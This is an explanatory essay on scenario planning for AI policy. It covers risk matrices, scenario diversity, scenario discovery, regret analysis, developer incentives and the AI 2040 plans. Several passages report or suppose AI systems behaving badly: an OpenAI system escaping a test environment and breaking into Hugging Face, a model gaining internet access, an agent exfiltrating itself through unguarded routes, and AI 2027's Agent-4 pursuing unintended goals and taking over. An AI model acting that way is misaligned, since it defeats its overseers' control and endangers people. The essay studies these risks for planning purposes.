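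Likelihood and consequences are best judged together. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviewed techniques from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and strongly recommended the risk matrix, a table of likelihood against consequences. In a risk matrix, a rare disaster can rank above a common but minor problem. Another version replaces likelihood with the vulnerability of whatever is at risk. That might suit the official better, since she can more easily find out how poorly a company guards its models than estimate the chance of a theft.

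Sarma and colleagues similarly advise planning for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging. Their bar for "plausible" is low, since they would plan for another 9/11 even if it seemed unlikely. "Challenging" is a separate criterion from "consequential" because they are especially interested in scenarios that nobody has prepared for properly. A cyberattack that the ministry rehearses every year may be consequential without being very challenging. The official would probably learn more from a scenario in which a model is stolen and no agency has the authority to investigate.

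These criteria favour bad futures, but Sarma and colleagues also give the case against preparing too much for them. Money spent on speculative dangers isn't available for present ones, early rules can favour large companies over start-ups, and nobody can count the inventions that a rule prevented. Taken far enough, the argument that it is worse to be unprepared than overprepared can justify almost any precaution. For security, though, they would still plan on the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught out by a dangerous capability is far worse than building the tests for it too early. That supports including the runaway scenario. It supports strict security less strongly, because that costs much more than testing.

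If the official scores every candidate on each criterion and adds up the scores, the result can depend heavily on the weights. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) found this in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, where they searched for good combinations of policies rather than scenarios. They had 31 possible measures for political manipulation with generative AI, and so more than two billion combinations (2^31). They searched these with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters the best combinations found so far. Equal weights on reducing harm, keeping costs down and following public preferences produced a few cheap and popular measures, while putting most of the weight on reducing harm produced a long and varied list. The official can keep her priorities visible by applying her criteria one at a time and noting which futures each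 of them removes.

### Making the scenarios differ

A set of scenarios can be poor even if each scenario is good. *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, a 2016 paper led by Henrik Carlsen of the Stockholm Environment Institute, describes two faults a set can have. Either all the scenarios stay close to business as usual, or the set arbitrarily mixes cautious scenarios with extreme ones. Guivarch, Lempert and Trutnevyte (2017), in *Scenario techniques for energy and environmental research*, describe the second fault as extreme in one direction and conservative in others. For example, takeoffs might last anywhere from a week to twenty years across the set, while governments behave the same way in every scenario.

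An analyst can avoid both faults by choosing the set whose two most similar members are as different as possible:

1. Choose a measure of difference. For yes/no parameters, count the parameters on which two scenarios disagree.
2. For every possible set of the right size, find the smallest difference between any two members.
3. Keep the set for which that smallest difference is largest.

Using the average difference instead can produce duplicates. Suppose the official wants four takeoffs lasting between one and ten years. If she chooses 1, 1, 10 and 10 years, the average difference between two scenarios is 6 years. If she chooses 1, 4, 7 and 10, the average is 5, although this is clearly the better set. The smallest difference is 0 years for the first set and 3 for the second, so maximizing it favors the better set.

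Carlsen and co-authors combine the two measures:

diversity = (1 − w) × smallest difference + w × average difference

The analyst chooses w, a weight between 0 and 1. With w at 0.5, the spread-out set scores 4 and the duplicates score 3. The duplicates score higher only if w is above 0.75.

Intuition doesn't reliably produce a diverse set. Carlsen and co-authors checked some existing storylines for climate research and found that they were not maximally diverse. In the later *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets* (2024), Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues found relatively good diversity in six global scenario sets. They also found a trade-off between covering the whole range of futures and avoiding redundancy. A new scenario may fill a gap but may also largely repeat its neighbours.

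Selecting for diversity alone also tends to pick odd futures at the edges. *Scenario search* describes a method for finding scenarios that are plausible and comprehensive as well as diverse. The method did better on all three than scenario matrices, standard archetypes and clustering, which Kilian and colleagues used. But the test used Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which simulated households move if too few of their neighbours are like them. Researchers can run that model repeatedly to see what it can produce, which nobody can do with a takeoff.

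More fundamentally, the measure of difference depends on the list of parameters. If the official lists "a binding treaty exists" and "the US and China have both signed a treaty" as separate parameters, treaties count almost double. And if every parameter has equal weight, a change in the number of leading companies counts as much as an AI escaping its developer.

### Starting from the ways a plan fails

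Scenario discovery starts from a plan instead of a list of futures. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a quantitative method that defines scenarios as sets of future states in which a proposed policy fails to meet its goals. It is part of robust decision-making, which aims for better decisions rather than better predictions, according to *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025).

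Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert published the best-known version in 2010. The analyst runs a computer model hundreds or thousands of times with different parameter values and marks the runs in which the plan fails. She then looks for a simple rule that picks out the failures, such as "growth is above 0.5 and efficiency is below 0.4". Such a rule is known as a box, because with two parameters it marks off a rectangle on a graph. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, judges a box by three measures:

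- **Coverage:** the share of all the failures that fall inside the box.
- **Density:** the share of the runs inside the box that are failures.
- **Interpretability:** how easy the rule is to understand, which gets worse as it adds boxes and conditions.

These usually conflict. A box around every run has perfect coverage and is useless, while a tiny box around one failure has perfect density and misses the rest. The usual search algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), looks for compromises:

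1. Start with a box that contains every run.
2. Cut a thin slice off one side, choosing the slice whose removal does most to raise the density.
3. Repeat, recording the coverage and density of each smaller box.
4. Let the analyst choose one of these boxes and drop any condition that makes little difference.
5. Remove the runs in that box and search the remainder for another.

EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* repeats the procedure on Bryant and Lempert's original data, which has 882 runs and 89 cases of interest. The smallest box has six conditions and contains only cases of interest, but just 45 of the 89. A larger box with four conditions contains about 75% of them, and they make up 77% of its runs. One of its conditions is not statistically significant, and dropping it leaves three: little biomass is available, the alternative to it is expensive, and demand responds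 weakly to price. This box holds 95 runs, 68 of which are cases of interest. The other 21 cases of interest are scattered among the 787 runs outside, and the algorithm can't find a second box that is good enough. An analyst who reported only the three-condition scenario would therefore miss almost a quarter of the cases of interest.

A more elaborate algorithm wouldn't necessarily help. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* found that a newer kind of decision tree, which can make slanted cuts, did no better than PRIM or CART, an established alternative to PRIM that also splits the runs with a decision tree.

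For takeoff, the model is the weak point. The official could take the growth equation that Shah and colleagues use, vary its two exponents, and mark the runs in which AI improves faster than parliament can legislate. She would then know which exponents produce those runs, but the equation leaves out factors such as theft and treaties. She can still apply the idea by hand. For each plan, she goes through her grid of combinations, marks those in which the plan fails, and looks for what they have in common.

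She should also look for more than one route to the same failure. Guivarch and colleagues describe a version of scenario discovery designed for this, which found that high greenhouse gas emissions can occur with either high or low growth in income per person. Similarly, a rival government might get hold of a model by bribing an employee at a careful company or breaking into a careless one. A rule about vetting staff would address only the bribery.

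### Filtering first, then spreading out

Scenarios chosen only for their differences may be irrelevant to the decision, and scenarios chosen only because a plan fails in them may all be very similar. Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues (2016) were the first to combine the two methods, in *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches*. They tested the combined method on infrastructure in the Volta, Orange and Zambezi river basins, adding the criteria in steps to see how each changed the selection.

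*Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making* (Eker and Kwakkel, 2018) uses a simple two-step version. Its example is an imaginary town that earns money by polluting a lake, which may never recover if the pollution passes a threshold. Eker and Kwakkel ran 500 scenarios with each of five randomly generated policies, for a total of 2,500 runs. They first kept only the 206 runs that were in the worse half on all four outcome measures. They then compared every possible set of four runs, more than 72 million sets, and kept the most diverse one.

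Eker and Kwakkel next designed policies for each of the four scenarios and tested them in 1,000 new scenarios. Many were more robust than policies designed for a single reference scenario, except at limiting peak pollution. But when they chose four scenarios at random instead, some of the resulting policies also did very well. So the procedure beats planning for one expected future, but it is less clear that it beats picking a few varied scenarios at random.

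The lake study also shows that scenarios that look different can call for similar policies. One of the four selected scenarios had high pollution and little economic benefit, and another was the most favourable of the set, yet the policies designed for these two were highly similar.

The official would need to choose her own filter, because Eker and Kwakkel cut at the median for convenience and don't recommend it as a general rule. They also warn that different policies fail under different conditions, so an analyst who looks only for the weaknesses of her favourite plan may select scenarios that hide the merits of another.

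### Measuring what a wrong choice would cost

Regret measures how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best available plan would have done there. If harm is measured in points, then:

regret of a plan in a future = harm under that plan − lowest harm under any candidate plan in the same future

In each future, the best plan has zero regret. If all the plans do equally badly in a future, they all have zero regret there, even if the stakes are high. Regret is therefore a better guide than stakes to whether a future can change the decision.

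A planner can compare plans by their maximum regret, which is the largest regret each has in any future she considers. This requires no probabilities, but a single far-fetched future can determine the ranking. If she is willing to estimate probabilities, she can multiply each of a plan's regrets by the probability of that future and add up the results to get the plan's expected regret. Expected regret always ranks the plans in the same order as expected harm, but it also lets her see which futures are responsible for the ranking.

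Regret also depends on which plans she has thought of. If someone suggests a better plan for one future, every other plan's regret in that future rises, even though those plans do no more harm than before.

### A worked example

Suppose the official describes the world in 2030 with four yes/no parameters:

- **R:** AI has made AI research at least three times as fast.
- **L:** One developer leads the others by at least a year.
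- **T:** A binding treaty limits AI development.
- **A:** A reliable method exists for aligning AI with its developer's goals.

In this invented example, all four answers are "no" at the start. None of the 16 combinations contradicts itself, so all are logically possible. The near-actual futures are the start itself and the four that differ from it in one parameter, which makes five. Suppose she sees no mechanism that would produce A by 2030, and thinks governments will sign a treaty only if rapid AI research frightens them into it. She then rejects every future with A and every future with T but not R, which leaves six foreseeable futures.

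In the table, RL means that R and L are "yes" and the other two are "no".

| | Foreseeable | Not foreseeable |
|---|---|---|
| **Near-actual** | Start, R, L | T, A |
| **Not near-actual** | RL, RT, RLT | LT, RA, LA, TA, RLA, RTA, LTA, RLTA |

Three futures pass both of the narrower rules, and eight pass neither.

She decides to work from the six foreseeable futures and wants any two of her scenarios to differ in at least two parameters. The six futures form three pairs whose members differ in only one parameter: start and R, L and RL, and RT and RLT. She can take only one future from each pair, so she can have at most three scenarios. Two sets of three meet the condition: start, RL and RT, or R, L and RLT. Any two futures in the same set differ in exactly two parameters, so both sets have the same diversity score, whatever the weight.

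Now suppose she has to choose between two laws. Strict security does 10 points of harm in every future, because it is expensive and slows useful research. Moderate security does almost none, which we can round to 0. Only strict security prevents a theft that would do 80 points of harm on average in RL, where a thief could take over a runaway that no treaty restrains. In the other five futures, assume that theft does too little harm to matter, because research is slow, rivals have similar models or treaty inspectors would notice a stolen one. In RL, strict security leads to 10 points of harm and moderate security leads to 80, so moderate security has a regret of 70.

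She sets the ten other futures aside and divides the probability among the six:

| Future | Probability | Regret of strict security | Regret of moderate security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 45% | 10 | 0 |
| R | 15% | 10 | 0 |
| L | 10% | 10 | 0 |
| RL | 15% | 0 | 70 |
| RT | 10% | 10 | 0 |
| RLT | 5% | 10 | 0 |

The official should choose strict security, even though moderate security is the better law in five of the six futures, which have a combined probability of 85%. Those five include the start, which is three times as likely as RL. Moderate security does so much worse in the sixth future that its expected regret is 70 × 0.15 = 10.5, compared with 10 × 0.85 = 8.5 for strict security. Strict security also has the lower maximum regret, 10 against 70.

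If she had considered only near-actual futures, she would have missed this, because RL differs from the start in two parameters. She could also have missed it by choosing scenarios for diversity alone. The set of R, L and RLT is just as diverse as the set of the start, RL and RT, but moderate security has no regret in R, L or RLT. If she looks for failures first, she has to include RL, because it is the only future in which moderate security fails badly, and she is left with the start, RL and RT.

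She can describe the failure with either of two rules. The rule "R and L" covers RL and RLT, so it has full coverage, but its density is only 50% if she counts each future once. Adding "and no treaty" raises the density to 100% but makes the rule longer. The extra condition is worth including here because it also suggests a third law, under which security becomes strict only if all three conditions hold.

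The three scenarios aren't a complete list of futures, so she shouldn't rescale their probabilities to add up to 100%. Rescaling would raise RL from 15% to 21% and make moderate security appear to have almost twice the expected regret of strict security (15 against 7.9). She could fill her fourth place with the version of RL in which the ministry learns of the runaway only after a theft. The two versions have the same answers to all four questions, so a diversity score would count them as duplicates, but they could call for different reporting rules.

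### Changing one judgement

The choice of law is sensitive to the probability of RL, p. The two laws have the same expected regret when 10 × (1 − p) = 70 × p, which gives p = 12.5%. Guivarch and colleagues use the term "crossover point" for a combination of values at which the preferred option changes. If the official lowered RL from 15% to 10% and gave the difference to the start, strict security would have an expected regret of 9 and moderate security only 7. Nobody can estimate the chance of such a future to within five percentage points, so she can say only that the two laws are close. The crossover point is more useful to her, because she can ask her experts whether they think RL is clearly more or clearly less likely than one in eight.

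The set of scenarios is even more fragile. Suppose she decides that the evidence for R isn't good enough, because METR's very rough estimate for Anthropic was a doubling, not a tripling, and a shortage of computing power for experiments might prevent the rest. Without R she loses RL, and she also loses T, since she could foresee a treaty only as a reaction to R. The two foreseeable futures that remain, the start and L, differ in just one parameter, so she can keep only one. Changing her mind about one mechanism has cut her set from three scenarios to one. It has also reversed her advice, because moderate security is now the better law in every future she can foresee.

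Other changes would enlarge the set. If she thought an accident with today's AI could also lead to a treaty, she would have eight foreseeable futures and could choose up to four that differ in at least two parameters. If she instead accepted a mechanism for A and kept her original view of treaties, she would have twelve futures and could choose up to six, two more than she has places for.

The set also depends on how she defines R. If she had defined it as AI research going twice as fast, instead of three times, she might have had to put "yes" for R at the start. RL would then differ from the start only in L and would count as near-actual. She should redraw the set with each of her closest judgements reversed before settling on it. If a future that could help her decide between her laws appears in one version but not another, she has a good reason to keep it.

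## When the future developers are unknown

The official's worked example described the leading developer only by whether it was at least a year ahead. But the damage from a theft also depends on which developer is ahead and what it does with its lead, and nobody in 2026 can tell her either. She can split the problem into five questions: who leads, by how much, what the leaders want, how much of their lead they would give up for safety, and what governments do about them.

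### Five questions about a developer

How much of a lead a company can use depends on who slows down with it. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo put American companies about six months ahead of Chinese ones. The best American company may be ahead of the next American one by much less than that. If it slows down alone, it can use only its lead over its closest rival, wherever that rival is, but if Washington slows all the American companies together, they can use the whole lead over China.

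Kokotajlo has also reported a very informal poll, by show of hands, on two of the questions. People expected the leading company to be about three months ahead and to give up about a third of that lead for safety, which allows about one extra month of safety work. In a show of hands, people can see one another vote, and nobody has to define what counts as a lead. The average would also be the same whether every likely leader would give up one month, or one in three would give up all three months and the others nothing. In the second case, a planner who counts on one month will be wrong whichever company leads.

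Strict security helps a cautious leader because a theft would shorten its lead, leaving it less time to use for safety. Security does less good if the leader wants power. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* argues that even if a company's superintelligence does as it is told, one person or a tiny group would control it for some months and could use it to take over the world. A law against theft would protect their control.

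Governments could also replace the developer altogether. In one of the alternatives in *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), the president merges the main American companies' staff, computing power and algorithms into a single project. So a reader was only partly right to object, when *AI 2040* was announced, that it left out a US government takeover of the AI companies. The official should consider such a takeover, because her ministry can't fine a foreign government the way it can fine a company.

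### What each rule assumes about developers

An analyst who stays close to the present assumes that the future leading developer will resemble today's leaders. Her picture of that developer would have been rather different in August 2026 than in June. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that until recently the companies had basically said they would race. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that in late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace the automation of AI research. According to Kokotajlo, OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed the letter.

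Almost anything developers might do is logically possible, because foolish choices aren't contradictory. A company could spend ten years building the best AI in the world and then delete it. Even with only three answers to each of the five questions, the official would have 243 combinations, and logic rules out only a few, such as those in which a company gives up half of a lead it doesn't have.

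The easiest evidence to find about what a developer will do is what its leaders say, but leaders can change their minds quickly, or appear to. In August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. A company can consistently refuse to slow down alone and still want everyone to slow down together, but an official who had read only the August statement might have expected Anthropic to oppose any slowdown.

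Procedures are usually better evidence than opinions. Fortune (2026) describes a new rule at OpenAI. Monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and if the staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they have to immediately pause the training run or test. OpenAI could drop the rule, but the official's law could require companies to report such a change. She would then learn that a company had become less cautious before she saw the consequences.

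### OpenAI's two pauses

Analysts often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, so they all race, even though they would all prefer that everyone slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the July letter's signers accepted this and wrote that no company could realistically slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". The *AI 2040* team likewise didn't expect the leader to slow down unilaterally to reduce existential risk.

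OpenAI then paused training twice. In July, one of its AI systems had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its safeguards. Its largest planned run stayed on hold after that. After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

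An analyst can therefore no longer assume that a racing developer never stops on its own. It is less clear how much of its lead such a developer would give up. The two pauses lasted a total of about 25 days, or just over a quarter of a three-month lead, which happens to be close to the one-third from the show of hands. But OpenAI may have lost less than 25 days of progress, because the August pause covered only part of its training, or more, because its largest run was still on hold.

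Both pauses followed an incident, and a company doesn't have to be altruistic to pause after one. Suppose two weeks' delay costs a company $200 million, and carrying on with weak safeguards brings a 5% chance of an accident that would cost it $10 billion. The expected cost of the accident is $500 million, so the company should pause even if it cares only about its profits. Late in a runaway, the same company might carry on, because it could lose its whole lead in two weeks and most of the harm from an accident might fall on other people.

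The official can reasonably write a scenario in which the leader pauses for a few weeks after a widely known accident, but she has much less evidence for one in which it pauses for six months over a danger that nobody has yet seen.

### How a published scenario can change what developers do

Developers and governments read scenarios about themselves, which can change what they expect their rivals to do. They may then act differently and make the scenario more or less likely, an effect called reflexivity. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on the site Kritik Bakış, observes that whether China races will depend partly on how fast Beijing thinks AI is progressing and how hard it thinks catching up would be. A scenario that convinced Beijing that superintelligence was two years away could start the race it described.

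A forecaster may therefore have to allow for the effect of her own forecast. Suppose the chance of a race is 20% if she publishes nothing, and every percentage point she announces adds 0.6 of a point, because rivals who expect a race prepare for one. Announcing 20% raises the chance to 32%, and announcing 32% raises it to about 39%. The only forecast that stays accurate after publication is 50%, since 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 50, but publishing it raises the chance of a race from 20% to 50%.

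Warnings can also make the outcome less likely. If the chance is 80% without a forecast and each percentage point announced lowers it by 0.6 points, the accurate forecast is again 50%, because 80 − 0.6 × 50 = 50. Publishing this forecast does good because it lowers the chance by 30 points. A forecaster choosing what to publish needs to know which of these cases applies, but she will rarely have the data to tell.

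*AI 2027* reached people who could act on it. Rodriguez and Cox report that millions read it, including US Vice President Vance. It also inspired another scenario, *Europe 2031*. It is much harder to show that anyone in power acted differently as a result. The employees' letter came out within weeks of *AI 2040*, but it also followed the Hugging Face incident, which could have persuaded people to sign even without the scenario.

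Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks the AI Futures Project is inadvertently reinforcing a harmful story about a race with China. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo might be right, but said that policymakers in Washington already think in terms of a race, so his team starts there and tries to show them a way out. That works unless readers remember only the race, in which case they may conclude that they need to go faster.

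The official has the same problem on a smaller scale. If she publishes a detailed scenario in which a thief copies a model, companies can use it to fix the weakness, but thieves can also learn from it. She could publicly describe the kind of weakness and send the details only to the companies.

### AI 2040: a future chosen because it would be better

Analysts can also select a future because they want people to bring it about. The AI Futures Project published an example, *AI 2040: Plan A*, on 9 July 2026. Thomas Larsen led the work, with Kokotajlo, Lifland, Greenblatt and two others. *Plan A* recommends that people carry out the plan and predicts what would happen afterwards. It uses a method called scenario scrutiny, in which someone with a policy tries to write a detailed, plausible story of the policy succeeding, and finds its weak points where the story is hard to continue.

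Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a scenario in which America makes good choices because the team decided that it would. Other countries still have to behave believably, which includes trying to thwart America when that is in their interest. The team also assumes that, without a deal, companies would automate AI research in 2030 and reach superintelligence that year or early in 2031. AI dominates the 2028 American election, and in 2029 the president proposes a joint slowdown to China. China accepts because it too fears losing control of AI, and because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

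The two governments don't trust each other, so the deal relies on checking:

1. In 2029, owners of large data centres and the companies that supply their chips declare what they have bought and sold. Inspectors from each country visit the other's sites. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power.
2. Meanwhile, all new training stops. Existing models go on serving customers, and engineers fit the data centres with devices that verify nobody is training a new one. Most other countries join.
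3. In 2030, research restarts in data centres where almost everything is public. Customers' conversations stay private in separate data centres, where slow connections between chips would make training very inefficient.
4. Dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. In 2035, AI matches the best human experts in every field, and its developers stop making it more capable while they work out how to trust it.
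5. In 2040, regulators loosen the limits and a careful approach to superintelligence begins.

A long delay creates its own danger because the world keeps building data centres. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power would make AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much would make it about ten times as fast. If the deal collapsed after a hundredfold increase, a takeoff that would once have taken a year might take five weeks. The team therefore wants both governments to have switches that destroy the new data centres. As a cruder safeguard, China would build its new data centres in Canada and America would build its in Mongolia. If the deal failed, each country could easily seize the other's data centres, so the owners would wreck them first.

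The team doesn't want to wait indefinitely either. Astral Codex Ten points out that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once someone can train a dangerous AI on a university's computers, inspectors can no longer find everyone who might do it.

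### Comparing the plans

*AI 2040* compares Plan A with the other main choices America could make in 2029. Hamamoto reports the team's estimates. The second and third columns are Lifland's medians, and the last shows the range across five of the authors. A takeover here means that an AI with goals its developers didn't intend seizes control.

| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI capable of takeover | Chance of avoiding takeover | Chance that the plan happens |
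|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | about 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's AI and spend the extra lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through American regulation | about 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | about 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | about 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

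Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. Plan C gives people only about five weeks more than Plan D, which is close to the month implied by the show of hands. That is very little extra time to explain the improvement from 25% to 40%, so either those weeks are extremely valuable or most of the improvement comes from how the company uses its money and computing power.

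Under another option, Plan S, governments stop frontier development indefinitely. The team is sympathetic to Plan S and thinks it might be better than Plan A. But it prefers Plan A because it expects a shutdown to collapse within about a decade, with less safety research completed by then.

The chance that Plan A happens depends partly on what people do, but an analyst who selected only likely futures would probably drop it and keep Plan D. By Lifland's estimates, moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would raise the overall chance of avoiding a takeover by 4.7 points (10% of the difference between 72% under Plan A and 25% under Plan D). Someone who can influence the choice could do more good by making that shift than by preparing for Plan D. After the Hugging Face incident, Kokotajlo raised his probability of Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered that of Plan D from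 30% to 20%.

The plans are options for an American president, but the official's government can't choose among them, so for her they are mostly scenarios. Her government may still have some influence. In the Plan C story, a group of countries including Britain, France, India and Japan pushes hard for a deal, but the deal fails when America refuses to admit Chinese inspectors.

Plan A would also change what her law needs to protect. If companies have to publish their research, she no longer needs to protect training methods from theft, but she would still need to protect the trained models, since publishing research doesn't mean releasing them. She can allow for this now by writing separate rules for models and methods, so that parliament can later repeal only the rules for methods.

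### Could Plan A happen?

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the team can't test a policy by assuming the political change it depends on. America and China may both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who should be ahead. China would like Plan A because it gets access to algorithms and time to catch up, but those are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that kept America far ahead as containment.

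Kokotajlo gives a partial answer in his interview with Rodriguez. He compares Plan A to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, in which leading powers also restrained themselves to get a deal. He adds that America has more to fear from its own AI than it had from its own bombs. A nuclear arsenal won't turn on its owner, and a president can't easily use one to become a dictator at home. If leaders in Washington believed this, they could gain from a deal even if they lost their lead. If they don't believe it by 2029, Friedman is probably right that no bargain is possible.

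Checking compliance is a separate problem. Friedman notes that, by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary systems don't exist yet and some of the core work hasn't started. Astral Codex Ten gives a more hopeful estimate of one or two years for the monitoring technology. The deal can also begin with declarations and visits, which need little new technology. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argues that China would gain by joining and cheating, since the deal slows America down either way. The team calculates that a secret project using hidden chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage, which makes cheating less dangerous but still tempting.

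The deal might not last long enough. Friedman cites the team's own estimate of a 48% chance that it collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. He also doubts that vulnerable data centres would keep the peace, since a government that mistakenly expected an attack might strike first. Kokotajlo argues that without the switches, frightened governments might fire missiles at each other's data centres. So they disagree partly about what would happen without the switches, which look reckless if the alternative is a calm world but quite sensible if it is a missile exchange.

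Kokotajlo now regrets that nothing important happens in the story until America and China make a deal. He thinks America should probably regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. In August 2026 the team proposed several ways to regulate them. For example, companies might have to reserve 70% of their computing power for customers, or automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The team expects this to slow China as well, because Chinese companies learn from American models and leaked algorithms. This version seems considerably more plausible than the original, because it begins with a law that one country can pass alone.

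James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, criticizes the story's economics, especially the year in which American output grows by 50%. The authors admit they are unsure of the figures. The case for slowing down doesn't depend on those figures, but the story's payments to citizens do, and the payments help explain why voters put up with losing their jobs.

### Separate plans for different levels of willingness

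*AI 2040* shows what might happen if governments were very willing to slow down. A planner who doesn't know how willing they will be can prepare for several levels at once. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, did this a year before *AI 2040*, which uses the same letters for similar but not identical plans:

| Greenblatt's plan | Who is willing to act | What that allows |
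|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years for safety work and a slow, controlled takeoff |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years of lead time for safety work |
| C | The leading company | 2–9 months, then a quick and possibly rough handover to AI systems |
| D | A small team inside the company | Whatever the team can do with limited computing power |

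Greenblatt also describes a Plan E, for a world with even less will to act. His estimates of the risk of an AI takeover range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E.

With this approach, each plan includes only work that its supporters could carry out. A ten-year research programme is no use to a team with three months. The official should likewise write rules for different levels of willingness, rather than one law for an average company, which may not exist. She could start with basic rules that work even if the company does as little as it can, such as requiring two people to approve any transfer of a model. Stricter rules could take effect if the leading company agreed to slow down, since a theft would then take away the time it had set aside for safety. Further clauses could cover inspectors sent under a treaty.

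She still has to divide her time among these levels, and she can't assume that every developer will stay at the same one. OpenAI paused in August while Anthropic saw no need to, and a company that is cautious in the spring may be less so by the autumn under a new chief executive. A plan for unwilling developers can also discourage willing ones. If the ministry announced that it expected only the minimum from companies, some of them might feel free to do no more than that.

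### Asking other people to play the developers

Someone who writes a scenario alone has to decide what every company and government does, and may make them all reason as she would. In a tabletop exercise, different people play the leading company, its rival and the governments, and an organiser works out the consequences of each round. The players have different aims and don't know everything the others know, so a plan can fail in ways its author didn't expect.

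In the tabletop exercises behind *AI 2027*, governments did anything from barely reacting to going to war. That range is a good reason to distrust any scenario in which governments have only one obvious response. The team also used tabletop exercises when it wrote *AI 2040*. Kokotajlo would like policymakers to go further and hold war games in which someone's job is to make the plan fail.

He told Lawfare about the Japanese navy's preparations for the Battle of Midway in 1942. In one war game, the officer playing the Americans had their fleet waiting to the north and wrecked the Japanese fleet. The planners rejected the result because they assumed, without checking, that the real Americans didn't know the attack was coming, and they went ahead. The Americans did know and were waiting, and Japan lost the battle because of the weakness the game had exposed.

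The official could run a much smaller game in an afternoon. She gives one player a company with a three-month lead and a private instruction about how much of that lead to give up. A second player runs a rival company, a third runs a foreign intelligence service that wants the model, and a fourth runs her ministry. They play once under moderate security and once under strict security. Then she changes the private instruction and they play again. If the intelligence service keeps stealing the model by bribing the same kind of employee, she has found a weakness to fix before June.

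She shouldn't treat the results as probabilities. If the leader pauses in six games out of ten, this may only mean that civil servants are more cautious than chief executives, or that none of the players stood to lose money. She could get better players by inviting people who have worked at AI companies, though some of them would have an interest in showing that strict security doesn't work. She would be safer using the games to find moves she had missed, and then looking for evidence that a real developer might make them.

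## When the future AI agents are unknown

The official can ask a civil servant to play a chief executive, but she can't ask anyone to play an AI that plans better than everybody in the room. She has the same difficulty when she writes scenarios alone. A company might look for a way round her law, but its managers think about as well as she does, so she can usually guess what they will try. An AI agent may find a way that she would never have thought of. Agents also influence one another, so a thousand copies of a model may do something that a single copy wouldn't.

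### Predicting the win but not the moves

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge once sent the editor John Campbell a story about a mind greater than any human one. Campbell rejected it, saying that no one could write such a story. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an encyclopedia entry on an idea that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named after Vinge, uses the chess computer Deep Blue to show that Campbell was partly right. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers couldn't predict every move, but they still knew it would try to win. Arbital's entry *Vinge's Principle* explains that as a chess program gets stronger, people can be surer that it will win but less sure of its next move.

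Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and an opponent with no idea which it will choose gives each a 5% chance. If a program that picks moves at random took Deep Blue's place, her forecast for the next move would be the same, but she would expect to win instead of lose. A strange move by Deep Blue should also worry her, because she has probably missed something, whereas a strange move by the random program is probably a mistake.

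A planner who gives each of an AI's possible actions a fixed probability can end up treating the AI like a program that acts at random. Suppose there are ten ways to copy a model out of a company, and each independently has a 5% chance of being unguarded. An agent that tries one at random has a 5% chance of getting out. An agent that can tell which ways are unguarded has about a 40% chance, because it needs only one of the ten to be unguarded.

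Greater ability doesn't always bring surprises or victory. In noughts and crosses, people already know how to play perfectly, so no computer can play better. A strong chess player will lose to a beginner if she starts with enough of her own pieces removed. The planner therefore has to consider what the agent has to work with as well as how capable it is.

A scenario about a highly capable agent can specify its goals, its resources and the probable outcome much more reliably than the steps in between. In one ending of *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-4 wants things that its developer doesn't. It stays inside the company and tries to make sure that the next model shares its goals, though many people would expect it to escape. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the leading companies control most of the chips, so an escaped AI would probably fall behind the ones still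 inside. Later in the story, AI systems kill almost everyone with a biological weapon, but Lifland thinks that once people let misaligned AI systems run everything, the outcome no longer depends on that particular weapon.

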